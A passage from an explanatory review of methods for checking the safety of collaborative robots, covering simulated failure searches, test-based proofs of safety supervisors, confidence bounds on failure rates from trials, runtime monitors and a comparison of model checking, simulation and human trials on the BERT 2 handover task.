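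Their robot arm guesses which of two bottles the person wants and helps the person reach it. Each scenario consists of the positions of the bottles and five sideways deviations in the person's path, each of up to five centimetres. The researchers set up a grid with the distance between the bottles on one side and the total deviation on the other, and filled it as follows:

1. Simulate 100 random scenarios and place each in the matching cell.
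2. If several fall into one cell, keep the one in which the robot took longest.
3. Pick a stored scenario, change it slightly and simulate it.
4. Store the new scenario if its cell is empty or if it took longer than the one already there.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4.

After 10,000 simulations, this method had filled 63% of the cells, compared with 48% for random sampling and 39% for a standard optimiser that looks for the single worst scenario. These percentages measure the variety of scenarios found, not the number of failures, because the grid also stores scenarios in which the robot succeeds.

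The search found a failure that surprised the researchers. When one bottle stood directly behind the other, the robot could stop at the nearer bottle and stay there, even though the person was steering almost perfectly towards the farther one. The program's cost calculation strongly favoured nearby bottles, so when the robot passed close to the first bottle, the program assigned a probability close to 1 that the person wanted it. Removing this part of the calculation fixed the fault.

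The simulated person also contributed to the failure by pushing the joystick more gently as the arm approached the next point on the planned path. The researchers confirmed that a person could free the arm by pushing hard, but would have to work against the robot.

A later study from the same university used a longer task, in which a person labels packages while a robot stamps them. Each simulation took a couple of minutes, so the researchers trained a neural network to predict the outcomes and used its predictions to choose which scenarios to simulate. This again produced a more varied set of difficult scenarios than random sampling. In one, the robot set off towards a package before it was clear which one the person wanted. The person wanted the same package, so the robot had to go all the way back to another.

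The researchers reproduced four of these scenarios with a real arm and a person who copied the simulated person's movements, so the failures are not just products of the simulator. But because the person followed a script, this does not show how often people would move that way on their own.

### Testing that amounts to a proof

Tests normally cannot prove that a program is correct. In 2021, two computer scientists at the University of Bremen showed how tests can prove this for one small but important part of a robot system, the safety supervisor. This program receives events such as "operator near the active welder" and responds with commands such as "stop".

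In their method, a model checker selects the supervisor's behaviour, as in the controller synthesis described earlier, and a code generator translates it into C++. The generator is hard to verify, so the researchers also derive a simpler description of the intended behaviour, called the test reference, and test the code against it.

A supervisor with only two states is enough to show how this works:

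| Current state | Person nearby | Area clear |
|---|---|---|
| Running | Command "stop", go to Stopped | No command, stay in Running |
| Stopped | No command, stay in Stopped | Command "resume", go to Running |

Three tests, each starting in Running, are enough to check this supervisor:

- clear, clear
- nearby, clear, clear
- nearby, nearby, clear

The supervisor answers the signal "clear" with "resume" only in Stopped, so its answer shows which state it is in. If the code has no more than two states and passes all three tests, it must respond correctly to every sequence of these signals, however long.

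The limit on the number of states is essential. Suppose the code has a hidden third state, which it enters after two "nearby" signals in a row. If it correctly outputs "resume" after a "clear" signal in that state, it passes all three tests. But it could also output "resume" after a third "nearby" signal and start the robot beside the person.

The Bremen researchers therefore inspect the source code automatically to confirm that it has the same number of control states as the reference. They also check that it contains the same conditions, such as a distance threshold. These conditions divide the possible sensor values into groups that the supervisor should treat alike, so testing one value from each group is enough. Finally, they deliberately insert errors into the code to check that the test equipment detects them.

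If these assumptions hold, passing the tests proves that the code and the reference give the same responses to the same inputs. The tests send events straight to the supervisor, so the result does not depend on how people behave. For the same reason, it does not show that the sensors will detect a person, that the robot can stop in time, or that the reference specifies the right response to each event.

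### Robots that have learned their behaviour

A growing number of robots act on the output of a neural network trained on examples or by trial and error, instead of on rules a programmer wrote. These robots lack much of what the Bristol and Bremen methods rely on. The program has no list of states from which engineers could build a model, and line coverage means little because a typical network runs the same lines of code whatever the person does. Complete testing is not possible either, because nobody can show that the network has only a small, known number of states.

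Monitors and searches still work, because they need only the positions, speeds and forces in the simulation. For this reason, the Karlsruhe researchers mention neural networks as a future use for their search. Engineers can still measure coverage by the situations the person and robot have been in, as with the grid of bottle distances and steering errors.

The Karlsruhe search assumes, however, that the robot always reacts the same way to the same worker behaviour. Some learned controllers choose partly at random, so a sequence of worker actions that was safe once may be dangerous the next time. If a robot hits the person in 5% of runs of a scenario, engineers need 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it happen. Running each of 10,000 scenarios 59 times takes 590,000 simulations. The Southern California researchers suggest averaging repeated runs, which suits a measure such as completion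 time but could hide a rare collision.

A robot can also keep learning after it has been tested. The Bristol engineers point out that tests prepared in advance suit systems that do not change, and that a robot still learning will need tests generated as it runs. As a more limited safeguard, engineers can put a fixed supervisor between the learned controller and the motors. They can test the supervisor completely, but it protects people only from hazards it can detect and has time to prevent.

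Language models offer another way to generate the person's behaviour. Given a description of the scene and the worker, a language model can choose the next action from a list of those the simulator can carry out. It can also produce vague requests, misunderstandings and changes of mind without anyone writing a plan for each. It would replace only the first stage of test generation, because the simulator still needs exact positions, timings and forces.

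A simulated worker can converse believably and still make mistakes more or less often than real workers do. To test this, engineers would have to give real and simulated people the same task with the same robot, then compare their errors and reaction times. Small trials allow only a rough comparison. If real people walk away in five of 100 handovers, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1.6% to 11%, so simulated rates of 2% and 10% would both fit the data.

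### Where simulation misleads

BERT 2's simulated partner has no elbows, torso or legs, so the robot can never bump into them. A full body would be hard to move realistically. The Karlsruhe virtual worker has an arm that can take any position within the limits of its joints, including some no one would adopt at work. It walks at a constant 1.6 metres per second and can turn sharply every fifth of a second. Someone therefore has to replay each hazard and judge whether it could really happen.

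Contact is also hard to simulate. The Karlsruhe program estimates collision force from the robot's speed but not its direction, so it can report a dangerous blow when the robot is moving away from the worker.

The first Bristol simulation assumed perfect sensors, so it could not reproduce accidents that begin with a wrong reading. The engineers later added random errors to represent a leg that wobbles in the robot's hand, a blocked view of the person and noise in the voice commands. These errors are more realistic, but if they are independent, they still make the test too easy when one cause affects several sensors at once. For example, a worker who leans forward may hide both face and hand from the cameras.

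A search for failures can also exploit mistakes in the simulator, because a failure caused by such a mistake looks like a real one. In the package-labelling study, the search found packages that the real arm could reach but the simulated one could not, because of a small error in the file that describes the robot's dimensions.

False alarms of this kind waste time, but engineers can usually spot them by replaying the run. Hazards that the simulator cannot represent are more serious, because the test results contain no sign of them. In the Karlsruhe parts-fetching example, the simulated worker always follows the expected walking route, so the search cannot find an accident caused by a shortcut.

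### A hazard is not a rate

Failure rates from these tests depend heavily on how engineers choose the simulated behaviour. In the table-assembly tests, BERT 2 failed to decide in time in 17% of the random tests that triggered the requirement, 26% of the agent tests and 57% of the model-checking tests. All three sets used the same robot program and simulator, and differed only in the simulated people. These percentages are not estimates of how often the robot would be late with real workers. To estimate that, engineers first have to tune the simulation to real people and sensors, as the Bristol team did for its 500 simulated handovers.

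The same applies to hazards found by a guided search, which concentrates on dangerous behaviour. The search that found a way round the sensor mat shows that a worker can reach the moving robot. To estimate the risk, engineers would also have to know how often workers take that route and how often the robot is within reach when they do. If a worker walks round the mat once in 200 shifts and the robot is within reach on a tenth of those occasions, the dangerous situation arises about once in 2,000 shifts. But engineers do not need this figure to decide on a cheap remedy such as a wider mat.

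## Trials with people and evidence from robots in use

Engineers can find out how often a robot fails with real people only by counting failures while people work with it. They can do this in a trial, where they control the conditions, or in service, where they mostly can't. Both methods give a number of failures and a number of attempts, and it is easy to read too much into these counts.

### Who takes part, and under what conditions

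Trials bring out behaviour that nobody thought to simulate. In *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a robot that pulls a sleeve onto a person's moving arm. Some participants had trouble lowering their arm in a long, narrow sleeve, and dragged the garment and the robot's gripper down. The robot had little practice with this because its simulator could not handle cloth on a moving arm and the people in its training recordings wore wide or stretchy sleeves. The sleeve ended up covering an average of 60% of the arm when participants lowered it, compared with 93% when they waved. Hao and colleagues suspect that the pulling and a blocked camera view both contributed to the lower coverage.

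Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dressing in Motion*, ran a similar trial with another robot.

| | Hao and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 12, aged 21 to 39 | 9, between 162 and 185 cm tall |
| Dressings | 264 | 252 |
| Arm movements | Six copied from videos, one improvised | Six set patterns, such as waving or using a phone |
| Start | Robot already holds the garment, arm within its reach | Robot already holds the garment, arm still until it is in the sleeve |
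| Garments | Two, both with long sleeves | Vest, shirt, windbreaker |
| Force limit | 18 newtons | 120 newtons |

The results in each row have limited scope. Hao and colleagues chose large movements to stand in for tremors, spasms and sudden shifts of posture. But a person having a spasm can't know when it will begin or stop it if the sleeve catches, while someone copying a movement from a video can do both. In an earlier session to collect training data, Hao and colleagues also asked people to move more slowly than they naturally would. This matters because Sun and colleagues found, in a separate test, that their robot got less of the sleeve on when people swung their arm through 80 to 100 centimetres about once a second.

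Ethics and safety rules also restrict what a trial can measure. Participants in Hao and colleagues' trial gave consent, could stop at any time, and were protected from forces much above 18 newtons because the trial ended at that force. Researchers therefore cannot use such a trial to estimate how often the robot would injure someone without that limit. The limit also affects what counts as success, since a dressing that briefly needs 50 newtons ends early under an 18-newton limit but may finish under a higher one.

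Researchers have to decide before the trial which events count as failures. In the data-collection session, Hao and colleagues told participants that they would repeat trials with "operational issues". Repeating a trial because a cable came loose is reasonable in a laboratory test of the control program. In someone's home, the same fault would leave the user with a jacket half on, so a trial of home use should count it as a failure.

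### What a count of failures shows

Suppose a robot completes *n* independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean series is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

If a robot completes 100 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3%. A robot with a higher failure rate would complete all 100 without a failure less than one time in 20. Showing a success rate of at least 95% at the same confidence level takes 59 trials without a failure, because 0.95^59 is just below 0.05 and 0.95^58 is just above it. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such trials.

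If failures do occur, the engineers can still support the same claim, but they need many more trials:

| Failures | Trials needed to show at least 95% success | Trials needed to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | About 30,000 |
| 1 | 93 | About 47,000 |
| 2 | 124 | About 63,000 |
| 3 | 153 | About 78,000 |

In Hao and colleagues' data-collection session, each participant went through 24 dressings in an hour or an hour and a half. At that pace, 30,000 dressings would take 1,250 sessions. Trials with people are therefore suited to finding common failures, but engineers need other evidence for claims about rare ones.

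Engineers also have to set the number of trials in advance. If they start counting again after every failure and stop at 59 successes in a row, almost any robot will eventually pass. One that fails 7% of the time would need about 1,000 trials on average. Restarting is acceptable if the engineers have corrected the fault, since they are then testing a different robot, but they should report the earlier trials as well.

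The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval is a common way to express the uncertainty in a success rate when a trial contains both successes and failures. Its lower end is the success rate at which a result this good or better would occur only 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the rate at which a result this bad or worse would be equally rare.

Sun and colleagues report a success rate of 89% over 252 trials, but those trials cover all the control methods they compared, and each method had only 36. A rate of 89% corresponds to 32 successes in 36 trials, which gives a confidence interval of 74% to 97%. Results for single movements are even less certain. The sleeve covered the whole arm every time people moved the arm up and down, but with 36 trials spread evenly over six movements, this happened only six times. Six trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 39%.

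The overall figure also depends on the mix of movements. When participants reached out to receive an object, the sleeve covered only half of the arm on average. A user who often reaches out this way would get worse results than the trial average, even if the trial had thousands of participants.

### Many trials with few people

These calculations assume that the result of one trial does not help predict the result of the next. Trials with the same person break this assumption because they share that person's build, strength, habits and opinion of the robot. People also learn and tire over repeated trials. Most participants in Hao and colleagues' first study had tired arms by the end, so the researchers limited the second study to 22 dressings per participant and varied the order of the movements.

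Suppose a robot always fails with one person in ten, perhaps because their elbow doesn't bend far enough, and never fails with anyone else. If 12 people each go through 14 dressings, there is a 28% chance (0.9^12) that none of them is such a person. The researchers would then record 168 dressings without a failure. If they treated these as independent, they would conclude that the failure rate is below 1.8%, when it is really 10%. They have shown only that the robot works with 12 people, and it could still fail with up to 22% of the population.

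Most cases lie between this extreme and full independence. Statisticians describe how similar one person's results are with a number *ρ*, from 0 (no more alike than results from different people) to 1 (always the same). With *m* trials per person, *N* trials are worth roughly

*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. If *ρ* is 0.2, the 168 dressings are worth about 47, which is fewer than the 59 needed to show 95% success even if none of them fails.

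Engineers who want to know how the robot performs with people in general should therefore recruit more people and give each fewer trials. But if 59 people do one trial each, they are all beginners, and the results can't show whether workers become careless after a month of faultless handovers. Researchers have to follow the same people for a month to find that out, and no single study of reasonable size can do both.

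Software tests have the same problem when one run affects the next. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that ignoring even slight correlation between failures can, in the worst case, lead to dangerously optimistic claims. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) found, using examples from nuclear power and self-driving cars, that a system that never fails during testing sometimes deserves less confidence than one that fails a few times. This may be because a clean record fits both a reliable system and one whose failures come in long, rare clusters, while a few scattered failures are evidence against clusters.

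### A real robot with virtual people

Engineers can also use trials to check a formal model's predictions. The Milan group did this with the version of its hospital model in which people tire at different rates. Lestingi and colleagues sent a small wheeled robot, a TurtleBot3, along the corridors of a university building. The robot, its battery and its sensors were real, but the people it led or followed were avatars in a simulation running at the same time. The avatars' tiredness was based on recordings of muscle activity, and an operator could make them stop or start from a keyboard.

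The trials consisted of 337 runs across three missions and took about 64 hours, including recharging. In the first mission, the robot led a young, healthy person from an office to a cupboard (110 runs). In the second, it followed an elderly, sick person along the same route (120 runs). In the third, it started with an almost empty battery (107 runs). The researchers used statistical model checking to predict the probability of success within various time limits, then calculated Clopper–Pearson intervals from the runs.

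| Mission | Time limit | Predicted success | Observed success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot leads | 75 s | 95% ± 5 | 95% ± 5 |
| | 50 s | 81% ± 5 | 80% ± 7 |
| | 40 s | 43% ± 5 | 50% ± 10 |
| | 34 s | 24% ± 5 | 25% ± 8 |
| Robot follows | 50 s | 95% ± 5 | 95% ± 5 |
| | 42 s | 83% ± 5 | 84% ± 7 |
| | 35 s | 41% ± 5 | 40% ± 9 |
| | 33 s | 22% ± 5 | 21% ± 7 |
| Low battery | 150 s | 0% | 0% |

Predictions and observations agree closely. The largest gap is just under seven percentage points, at 40 seconds in the first mission, and even there the ranges overlap. In the third mission, the model predicted that the battery would run out before the robot reached its charger, and all 107 runs failed.

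The table's rows for each mission come from the same runs judged against different time limits, so they are not independent evidence. A run that takes 45 seconds counts as a success under a 50-second limit and a failure under a 40-second limit. The margins are also wide enough to hide an error of several percentage points in the model. Halving the ten-point margin would take about four times as many runs.

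A more serious limitation is that the researchers used the same formal model of a person to make the predictions and to generate the code that moved the avatars. If real patients stop more often than the model assumes, the avatars still won't, and the predictions will match the observations anyway. Lestingi and colleagues acknowledge that the results do not conclusively prove that the model describes people accurately.

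The comparison does test the rest of the model, including how the robot moves, how quickly its battery drains and how it exchanges data with its controller. The battery check was particularly sound because the researchers fitted a discharge curve to three full cycles and compared it with a fourth that they had not used for fitting. The largest difference was about half a percentage point. Researchers could check the human model in a similar way by fitting it to some patients and testing it on others.

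Lestingi, Askarpour and colleagues had earlier done the reverse in *A Deployment Framework for Formally Verified Human-Robot Interactions* (2021), where real users interacted with a simulated robot. They say their model of the person covers only part of how people behave. Neither paper compares the predictions with what happens when real people interact with a real robot.

The group later ran three longer missions with doctors and patients, again as avatars, but only five times each. All five runs of one mission succeeded within the longest time limit, where the model had predicted 93%. A robot with a true success rate of 55% would also succeed in all five runs one time in 20. Lestingi and colleagues say the somewhat larger errors in these missions do not indicate a fault in the model, because there were so few runs, but for the same reason the smaller errors are not evidence that the model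 is right.

### Updating a model from logs

A robot in daily use soon performs more handovers than any trial, and engineers can use its logs to correct the probabilities in a model. Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots*, give a simple rule for events that happen regularly. The engineers start with an estimated rate *λ*₀ and decide how many hours of observation, *t*₀, that estimate is worth. After *n* events in *t* hours, the new estimate is:

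*λ* = (*t*₀*λ*₀ + *n*) / (*t*₀ + *t*).

Suppose engineers expect a worker to walk away from the robot 0.02 times an hour, and trust this estimate as much as 100 hours of data. The logs then show 18 such events in 300 hours, or 0.06 an hour. The new estimate is (2 + 18) / 400, or 0.05 an hour. It is closer to the logged rate than to the original estimate because the logs have three times the weight. With the new rate, the model's estimate of the chance that a worker stays for a whole two-hour job falls from 96% to 90%.

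Experts may judge the starting values differently, so Zhao and colleagues let engineers enter ranges. If *λ*₀ is between 0.01 and 0.04 and *t*₀ is between 50 and 200 hours, the same logs give a rate between 0.040 and 0.057, and the chance that the worker stays is between 89% and 92%. The resulting ranges account for disagreement over the starting values but not for chance variation in the logs.

The rule works poorly for a serious accident that has never happened. Suppose two engineers both expect one accident in 10,000 hours. The first gives this estimate the weight of 1,000 hours of data, and the second gives it the weight of 100,000. After 10,000 hours without an accident, the first engineer's estimate falls to one in 110,000 hours, while the second's falls only to one in 11,000. This tenfold difference comes entirely from the weight each engineer gave the initial estimate.

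For such events, Zhao and colleagues need only a few partial beliefs, such as an 88% chance that the rate is below some value and a 10% chance that it lies between that value and another. Their method then finds the lowest and highest estimates that any starting belief of this form could give. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) similarly calculates a worst case for the probability that software will run without failure.

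Zhao and colleagues tested their method on a simulated underwater robot that inspects and cleans the anchor chains of floating wind turbines. The robot must keep the chance of catastrophic damage below 5% and save enough energy to finish the mission. At the third chain, all eight plans for the rest of the mission met these limits. Cleaning failed, the robot updated its rates, and seven plans still met them. After a second failure, five did, and the third attempt succeeded. No person takes part in this mission. The same formulas would apply to a human–robot team, but people, unlike chains, may change their behaviour after a robot has worked well for a month.

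### When old records stop applying

Using a robot's logs to update estimates assumes that the future will resemble the period the logs cover, and a new software version can make that assumption false. If a robot does 10,000 handovers a month and gets a new version every month, no version reaches the 30,000 handovers needed to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000.

Engineers can carry evidence over from the old version only if they assume something about the new one, for example that it is at least as safe. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) mentions recent methods that state such an assumption explicitly and combine the earlier record with the little data available for the new version. But an update that fixes one fault can introduce another, so the assumption needs evidence, such as the results of repeating all earlier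 tests on the new version.

The same paper describes releasing a system in stages. Engineers begin with limited use and predict only a short period ahead, then extend both as the record of safe operation grows. A factory could start with two handover stations and a supervisor, and add stations after each month without a safety incident. This way, few people are exposed to the robot while the evidence is weakest.

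New staff can also make old records misleading, even if the robot stays the same. Suppose experienced workers fumble 1% of handovers and newcomers 5%. If one worker in ten is new, the overall rate is 1.4%. If the factory hires for a busy season and half of the workers are new, the rate rises to 3%. Engineers can correct for this if the logs include each worker's experience, though recording it may require the workers' agreement.

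Near-miss rates are harder to correct, because many near misses are never reported. If workers report one in five, the estimated rate is a fifth of the true one. The estimate can fall while the work gets more dangerous, for instance if a manager blames someone for a reported incident and others stop reporting.

Automatic logs don't depend on anyone's willingness to report, but the robot can log only what it detects. For example, BERT 2 registers that it has opened its hand, but if the worker then drops the leg, the log may still record the handover as a success. Engineers can estimate how many failures the log misses by having someone watch a random sample of handovers on video and comparing the results with the log.

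### Monitors that can stop the robot

Logs help engineers after an event, but a runtime monitor can slow or stop the robot during it. *LeanSafeHRC* (Rashid, 2026) presents such a monitor, written in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs about programs. The monitor receives the distance between person and robot, the robot's speed, the contact force, and whether a person or an emergency signal is present. It then assigns one of four risk levels and picks one of four actions.

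| Risk level | Typical trigger | Allowed actions | Chosen action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Nobody present, or person far enough away | All four | Continue |
| Warning | Person within the warning distance, or robot too fast | Slow down, protective stop, emergency stop | Slow down |
| Danger | Person within the stop distance, or too much force | Protective stop, emergency stop | Protective stop |
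| Emergency | Emergency signal | Emergency stop | Emergency stop |

Rashid proved three main properties of the monitor for every possible input. It always picks an allowed action. It lets the robot continue unrestricted only if the risk level is "safe". And it never picks a more severe action than the risk level requires, so it doesn't stop the robot when slowing down is enough.

The proofs are about the same definitions that run as the monitor. This is more useful than verifying the table itself, which has only 16 combinations of risk and action and could be checked by hand. With most formal models, somebody also has to show that the program matches the model, as the Bremen researchers did for their supervisor by testing. Here, if a programmer changes the monitor in a way that breaks one of the properties, Lean rejects the proof.

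The proofs do not cover the sensor readings. If a camera misses a worker, the monitor receives "nobody present" and selects "continue", as its rules require, while the arm moves towards the worker. The second property still holds, because "safe" in the proof means only that the monitor has assigned that level.

The proofs also don't cover the choice of thresholds. In the earlier example, the person walked at 2 metres per second and the robot took 0.4 seconds to stop, so it needed a distance of one metre. If an engineer sets the stop distance to 20 centimetres, the robot may not stop in time, but all three properties still hold. They hold even if someone mistakenly sets the stop distance larger than the warning distance. Rashid leaves validation of the thresholds to the builders of each application.

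The monitor also assumes a ranking of actions in which stopping is always at least as safe as continuing. That suits a robot arm swinging near a worker, but stopping can hurt someone whose arm is halfway into a sleeve. A handover also requires contact between person and robot, so a fixed stop distance would end every handover before it succeeded. BERT 2 would need different rules for that stage, and new proofs if those rules changed the structure of the monitor.

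Rashid ran the monitor on seven invented situations, including one with a person at a safe distance but too much contact force. Its response matched the proof each time. It has not been run on a physical robot or with live sensor data, so nobody knows how often noisy readings would cause unnecessary stops. This matters for safety because workers may look for ways to switch off a monitor that keeps interrupting them.

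### Estimating risk during dressing

Rashid's monitor assesses each moment separately, so it treats a sleeve that has caught three times in a minute the same as one that has caught once, if the forces are equal. The monitor in *Symbolic Runtime Verification and Adaptive Decision-Making for Robot-Assisted Dressing* (Rafiq, Vázquez and colleagues, 2025) learns from what has happened so far. It uses a Markov chain with ten main stages, from normal dressing through a possible snag to recovery or giving up.

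The monitor updates the chain's probabilities with a rule much like that of Zhao and colleagues, except that recent observations count for more. Suppose the engineers expect a snag in 10% of attempts and give this estimate the weight of ten observations, and each observation loses about 9% of its weight with every new one. The robot then makes ten attempts, three of which snag. The estimated chance of a snag rises to 25% if these were the last three attempts, but only to 15% if they were the first three.

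Discounting old data lets the robot adjust to a user who is getting tired, but it also prevents the robot from learning how often rare events happen. At this rate of forgetting, all past observations together never weigh more than 11 new ones. After a long period without snags, a single snag raises the estimate from almost zero to about 9%, even if snags happen only once in 200 attempts.

Running a model checker during dressing could take too long, so Rafiq and colleagues do that work beforehand. The model checker turns each requirement into a formula with the uncertain probabilities left as letters, and the robot only has to fill in its latest estimates. One formula gives the probability that a snag gets worse unnoticed:

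*P* = (99 − 98*d* − 100*dm*) / (100 − 88*d*).

Here *d* is the probability that the robot detects a possible snag, and *m* is the probability that it then keeps watching for another step without acting. With *m* at 0.1, lowering *d* from 0.9 to 0.8 raises *P* from about 9% to 43%. In the model, a snag that gets worse unnoticed always makes the robot abandon the task, and one requirement limits the chance of abandonment to 10%. The lower detection rate would therefore push that chance over the limit, and the robot would slow down, press less hard or stop.

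A formula prepared in advance can also fail where a fresh run of the model checker would not. If *d* is 0.9 and *m* is 0.5, the formula gives −1.6, which is not a probability. This happens because the formula fixes the model's other probabilities at values that are incompatible with such a large *m*. A robot that puts live estimates into the formula must first check that they are possible together.

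Rafiq and colleagues evaluated the formulas over ranges of chosen values, not with data from people being dressed. They had tested the robot's simpler reactions, such as slowing down when a user reports pain, in physical trials with staged snags. The model covers only snagging and leaves out the continuous movement of arm and cloth. To justify the 10% limit for a care home, engineers would also need to know what happens to a resident when the robot stops halfway, and whether a carer is close enough to finish the job.

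## Comparing the three methods on one handover task

Model checking, simulation and trials with people can each produce a success rate for the same handover. If the rates differ by more than chance would explain, at least one is wrong or measures something different, and engineers can learn a lot by finding out which. Webster and colleagues turned this comparison into a procedure, corroborative V&V, and tried it on BERT 2's table-leg handover. Their methods at first gave success rates of 100%, 80% and 88%, but the final rates differed by only 0.2 percentage points.

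### The procedure

Each method needs something that represents the team and a version of the requirement that suits the method.

| Method | What represents the team | Form of the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Model checking | Formal model | Formula in temporal logic |
| Simulation | Simulator running the robot's own program | Assertion monitor |
| Trials | Real robot and volunteers in a laboratory | English text, applied by an observer |

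Engineers check one requirement with several methods and compare the results. If the results disagree, Webster and colleagues consider three possible causes. The model of the team may leave something out or contain a wrong number. The formula, monitor or text may not mean the same thing as the original requirement. The software tool may also have a bug or round its numbers. The engineers correct the fault and repeat the check until the results agree or they run out of time or money.

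A disagreement between methods does not show which one is wrong. Suppose a model checker finds that the robot can let go too early, but this never happens in simulation. The robot may have a fault that the simulated tests missed, the formal model may allow behaviour that cannot occur, or someone may have written the formula being checked incorrectly. If engineers trust the model checker's result, they can change the robot's design, but they then have to update the simulator and the laboratory set-up to match. If not, they can get evidence from another method before changing the design.

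Webster and colleagues don't prescribe an order for the methods, because each result affects what is worth doing next. For BERT 2, they began with the formal model and the simulator to learn as much as possible before paying for trials.

*Modeling and Simulation Based Engineering in the Context of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes a similar comparison for an imagined assembly cell in which a robot waits for a worker's gestures. If the results disagree, engineers have to revise the model of the worker, the rules of the interaction or the limits on timing. In the BERT 2 case, one of the faults was in the model of the worker.

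Engineers can also deliberately look for disagreements. *Integrating Formal Verification and Simulation-based Assertion Checking in a Corroborative V&V Process* (Schwammberger, Harper and colleagues, 2022) proposes running simulated tests of automated cars at the limits of the assumptions behind a proof. The first formal model of BERT 2 assumed that the leg stays in the robot's hand until the robot lets go, so such a test for BERT 2 might use a heavy or slippery leg.

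### Two targets for the success rate

Webster and colleagues require the handover to succeed in at least 95% of attempts in a hypothetical factory, and at least 60% in a research laboratory, where the robot only has to show that the idea works.

They wrote seven other requirements but compared the methods on the success rate first, because almost anything that goes wrong lowers it. A number can also show disagreements that a yes-or-no answer would hide. For example, two methods that gave 80% and 100% would seem to agree if judged only on whether they met the 60% target.

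The researchers applied all three methods to what they call the typical use case, in which the person knows how to work with the robot and wants the handover to succeed.

### Almost 100% from the formal model

The formal model had about 300 lines of code in nine modules. Four modules represented the worker's decisions, gaze, hand position and pull. Another four represented the robot, with one for its decisions and three for its sensors, and the last kept time.

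The worker in this model never gets bored and leaves, and always looks at the leg, holds it and pulls on it correctly. But the sensors make mistakes. The researchers had no data on how often, so they assumed that each sensor was right 95% of the time.

With these numbers, the model checker PRISM calculated a success probability of 0.999995, or about one failure in 190,000 handovers. This is surprisingly high, because the robot's three sensors are each wrong one time in 20, so all three are right at once only 86% of the time (0.95³).

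The result was so high because the modelled robot could read its sensors repeatedly, and failed only if it had not received three correct readings after 100 seconds. If each set of readings is independent of the last, the chance of failure shrinks quickly. After six sets, for example, the chance that none was fully correct is about 0.143⁶, or one in 120,000.

Webster and colleagues knew that the 95% was a rough guess and planned to replace it with better figures. The repeated readings were the more serious error, which better figures could not correct.

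### Dropped legs in the simulator

In their first simulated handovers, the researchers saw the robot sometimes drop the leg while picking it up or carrying it. The formal model did not include this event.

The assertion monitor was not designed to catch a dropped leg either. It started only after all three sensor checks had succeeded, then waited for the robot's decision and checked that the robot had released the leg. If the robot had already dropped the leg, the monitor might never start, or it might record a success because the robot opened an empty hand. It would also not count a run in which a sensor missed the worker's pull. The monitor therefore measured only how often the robot let go after its checks succeeded, rather than how often handovers succeeded.

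The researchers wrote a new monitor that started as soon as the robot grasped the leg. It checked repeatedly that the leg was still touching the robot's hand, then that the sensor checks succeeded, and finally that the robot let go. By this measure, 80 of 100 simulated handovers succeeded.

Dropped legs were the main reason for the gap between 80% and 100%. The simulated robot dropped about one leg in five, while the robot in the formal model never dropped any. At this stage, the researchers could not tell which figure was more accurate.

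### Testing the real robot

Measuring how often BERT 2 drops the leg required no volunteers. The robot picked up and carried the leg 100 times on its own and dropped it three times. The 95% confidence interval for the drop rate is 0.6% to 8.5%, so the formal model and the simulator were both wrong.

A simulator can also make a robot look better than it is. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a project on a robot arm that catches space debris. Some of the arm's requirements appeared to hold in simulation, but tests on a physical rig revealed hardware limitations.

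The simulated BERT 2 dropped too many legs, so its 80% success rate probably underestimated the real robot's. The real robot therefore seemed likely to reach at least 60%, and the researchers decided that trials with people were worth the expense.

Ten volunteers then did ten handovers each, and 88 of the 100 succeeded.

| Volunteers' experience of robotics | Successes out of ten for each volunteer |
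|---|---|
| None | 7, 9 |
| Postgraduate students | 8, 10, 10 |
| Postdoctoral researchers | 6, 9, 10, 10 |
| Entrepreneur | 9 |

If the handovers were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 80% to 94%. The trials alone therefore indicate that the robot meets the 60% target and misses the 95% target.

The researchers found no significant effect on success from either the volunteers' experience or the number of handovers they had already done, though they note that a larger group might reveal weak effects. They did not report a test for differences between individuals. Two of the ten volunteers accounted for seven of the 12 failures. If all ten had the same underlying failure rate, a spread at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time, so some people may well have had more trouble with the robot than others.

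### Tuning the simulator

The researchers reviewed the videos and logs to find the cause of each failure. The robot dropped the leg twice. In seven handovers it failed to detect the volunteer's pull, and in three it failed to detect that the volunteer's hand was on the leg. The researchers divided each count by the number of handovers in which that failure could have occurred. For the sensor failures this was 98, because the two handovers in which the robot dropped the leg never reached that stage.

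They then adjusted the simulator to produce each kind of failure about as often as the trials had:

- **Dropped legs:** They replaced default settings for weight, materials and the robot's joints with more realistic estimates.
- **Missed hand positions:** In the trials, the motion-tracking system had briefly lost the leg and placed it somewhere else. The robot measures the hand's position relative to the leg, so the hand seemed to be in the wrong place. The researchers made the simulated tracker misplace the leg in 3.1% of readings.
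- **Missed pulls:** In these trials, volunteers had pulled more gently than usual. The recordings did not show the exact forces, so the researchers lowered the simulated person's minimum pull by trial and error, from 5 newtons to 1, until the failure rate was about right.

The last correction was to the model of the person. The simulated worker had always pulled hard enough for the robot to detect the pull, but some real people did not.

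The researchers then ran 500 new simulations:

| Outcome | Trials with people | Tuned simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Successful handover | 88 of 100 (88.0%) | 439 of 500 (87.8%) |
| Program crashed | 0 of 100 | 1 of 500 (0.2%) |
| Robot dropped the leg | 2 of 100 (2.0%) | 8 of 499 (1.6%) |
| Robot missed the person's gaze | 0 of 98 | 0 of 491 |
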